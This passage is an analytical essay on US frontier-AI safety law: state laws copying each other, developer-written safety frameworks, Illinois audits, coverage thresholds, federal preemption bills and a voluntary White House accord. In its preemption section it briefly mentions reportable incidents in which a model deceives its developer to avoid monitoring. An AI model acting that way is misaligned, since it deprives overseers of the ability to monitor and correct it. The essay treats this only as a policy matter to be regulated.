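The three laws are alike because the later states copied the first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, including by removing the ban and the larger penalties.

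OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws until they add up to a national rule, which Congress can later adopt. Laws in three states were enough to have much of the effect of a national rule. A developer publishes its safety framework online, where people in the other 47 states can read it, and it has little reason to test the same model differently for sale in California and Ohio.

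By copying each other, states made their laws uniform without a national ceiling on how strict those laws could be, though New York lost its strictest provisions as a result. Copying also let states build on each other's work. New York shortened California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois copied the shorter deadline and added an audit requirement. Neither improvement would have been possible if Congress had made California's law a national ceiling in 2025.

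### Letting developers write the rules

The safety framework is an unusual response to the demand for certainty because the law lists the subjects it must cover but leaves the content to the developer. Those subjects include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft. In Illinois, the developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

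Letting each developer write its own framework avoids the worst problem with precise rules, which is that they go out of date. When a better test for biological weapons risk comes along, a developer can start using it the same week, without waiting for anyone to amend a statute. The developer also knows exactly what the framework requires, because it wrote the document.

The drawback is that each firm sets its own standard and can be penalized for promising too much. Suppose one developer promises to run twenty named tests before each release and runs nineteen, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs five. The first has broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has followed its own. A lawyer advising either company would probably recommend the vaguer wording because it commits the company to less, although it also gives the public less information.

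Competition and reputation discourage weak frameworks, since a developer with an embarrassingly thin one may lose customers and staff. Lawsuits also help, because none of the three laws treats following a framework as a defence to a claim for damages. But a lawmaker who wants frameworks to improve safety needs somebody other than the developer to judge whether they are good enough.

### What the auditor checks

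States have differed on whether to require independent audits. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some models, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but SB 53 included neither. New York legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE bill before it became law. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in the same session in which its legislature considered but did not pass the liability shield in SB 3444.

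From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

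Illinois's audit requirement should catch a developer that promised twenty tests and ran nineteen. It does much less about a developer that promised only "appropriate testing", because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, and the law lets the company write its own framework.

Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks and precautions were adequate. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

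The bill's definition of "adequate" should be revised. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example, with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, has an expected harm of $2 billion. If it would also bring $50 billion of benefits, it would pass even if its developer refused to spend the $200 million that would halve the risk. That precaution is well worth taking, because it would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion. Since the test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, the more useful a model is, the more of these inexpensive precautions its developer could skip.

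The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. But the immunity means that lenient verifiers would not have to pay a share of the costs of an accident, so the bill relies on licensing to discourage leniency. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved had inadequate precautions that it had not pointed out. Losing its licence is a real threat to a company whose only business is verification, provided officials are willing to revoke it.

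### Thresholds

All three state laws set numerical thresholds for coverage. A developer can count its computing operations and revenue, so it can tell whether it is covered without hiring a lawyer, and small companies know they can ignore most of the law. These thresholds do less damage than a fixed safety test would, because they determine who has to assess a model's risks without defining which models are safe.

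The thresholds can still go out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 will take 4 × 10^25 in 2028, putting it below the threshold even though it is just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. The bill directs officials to consider efficiency improvements when they review the thresholds, yet those improvements are mainly a reason to lower the computing threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to do that. Letting the department move the thresholds in both directions, with notice, would reduce firms' certainty only slightly.

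Revenue is a poor measure of danger as well. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train an extremely capable model and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would be exempt from the framework requirement in all three states. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but a developer counts as large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue, so the start-up would still be exempt. Requiring either condition instead of both would fix this, though the revenue threshold would then need to be higher to avoid covering companies of modest size.

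### Washington's attempts to replace state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones. In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to look at withholding some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

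The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on developer liability and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency. The technology industry praised the framework, but there was no consensus in Congress.

Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still have regulated how people deployed and used AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that ending preemption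 after three years would force Congress to stay involved.

The draft shows how a national ceiling can weaken state rules. It would have replaced the 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois with a 15-day deadline for most serious incidents. It left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which the state laws cover. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and exempted smaller developers from any equivalent requirement.

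The draft also would not have given firms all the certainty they wanted. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws mix development with deployment. For example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply with a state law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users. The clause meant to end legal uncertainty would therefore have led to lawsuits over whether such laws regulated development.

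### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reports that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought it was the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

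The sponsors rewrote the frontier safety provisions in seven weeks. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass general laws, protect children and regulate the use of AI. The bill would restore deceptive behaviour to the list of incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No state law in the table includes this power.

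Several critics changed their minds. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because its preemption is narrower. In her office's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also sees flaws. Trahan's staff chose these endorsements, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaces state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

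The preemption clause still has two problems. The sponsors narrowed its scope but gave it no expiry date. Congress could keep the narrower scope and restore the three-year limit. The clause would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to write their frameworks and arrange their first audits, so California's requirements could lapse months before the federal ones began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, and this would place very little extra burden on developers.

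The clause is also unclear about which state duties it covers. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations but does not define "new", so California could argue that SB 53 survives because it predates the bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at all three state laws, and naming them in the bill would settle the question.

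A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would set federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of it in November 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" and complains that companies now write their own rules. Maloy says it would give companies clear rules while leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Both parties are therefore divided over preemption. Some Republicans care more about states' rights than about a national market, and some Democrats will accept a ceiling in return for federal enforcement.

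None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will expire in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

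### The White House Accord

With Congress stuck, the administration turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the Accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

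The administration's AI task force later met the six companies and set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that board reviews are due in January. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a requirement to use them, but the question is a good one because auditors, like private verifiers, can compete to be lenient.

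A company that misses one of these deadlines breaks no law. The Accord could still gain legal force through negligence cases, because courts consider an industry's normal practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Control standards agreed under the Accord could also end up in the frameworks that developers must follow by law, because California requires developers to describe how they take account of industry best practices and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision.

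That would give firms some of the certainty they want, on terms they helped to set. American judges have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care, which reduces the danger that courts would treat the Accord as proof of adequate care. In 1928 two tugs lost barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that had done everything in the Accord could likewise lose a case if it had ignored a cheap and obvious test. A developer that never signed might have a harder time, since the victim's lawyer could ask why it had no outside auditor when six other companies had promised to hire one.
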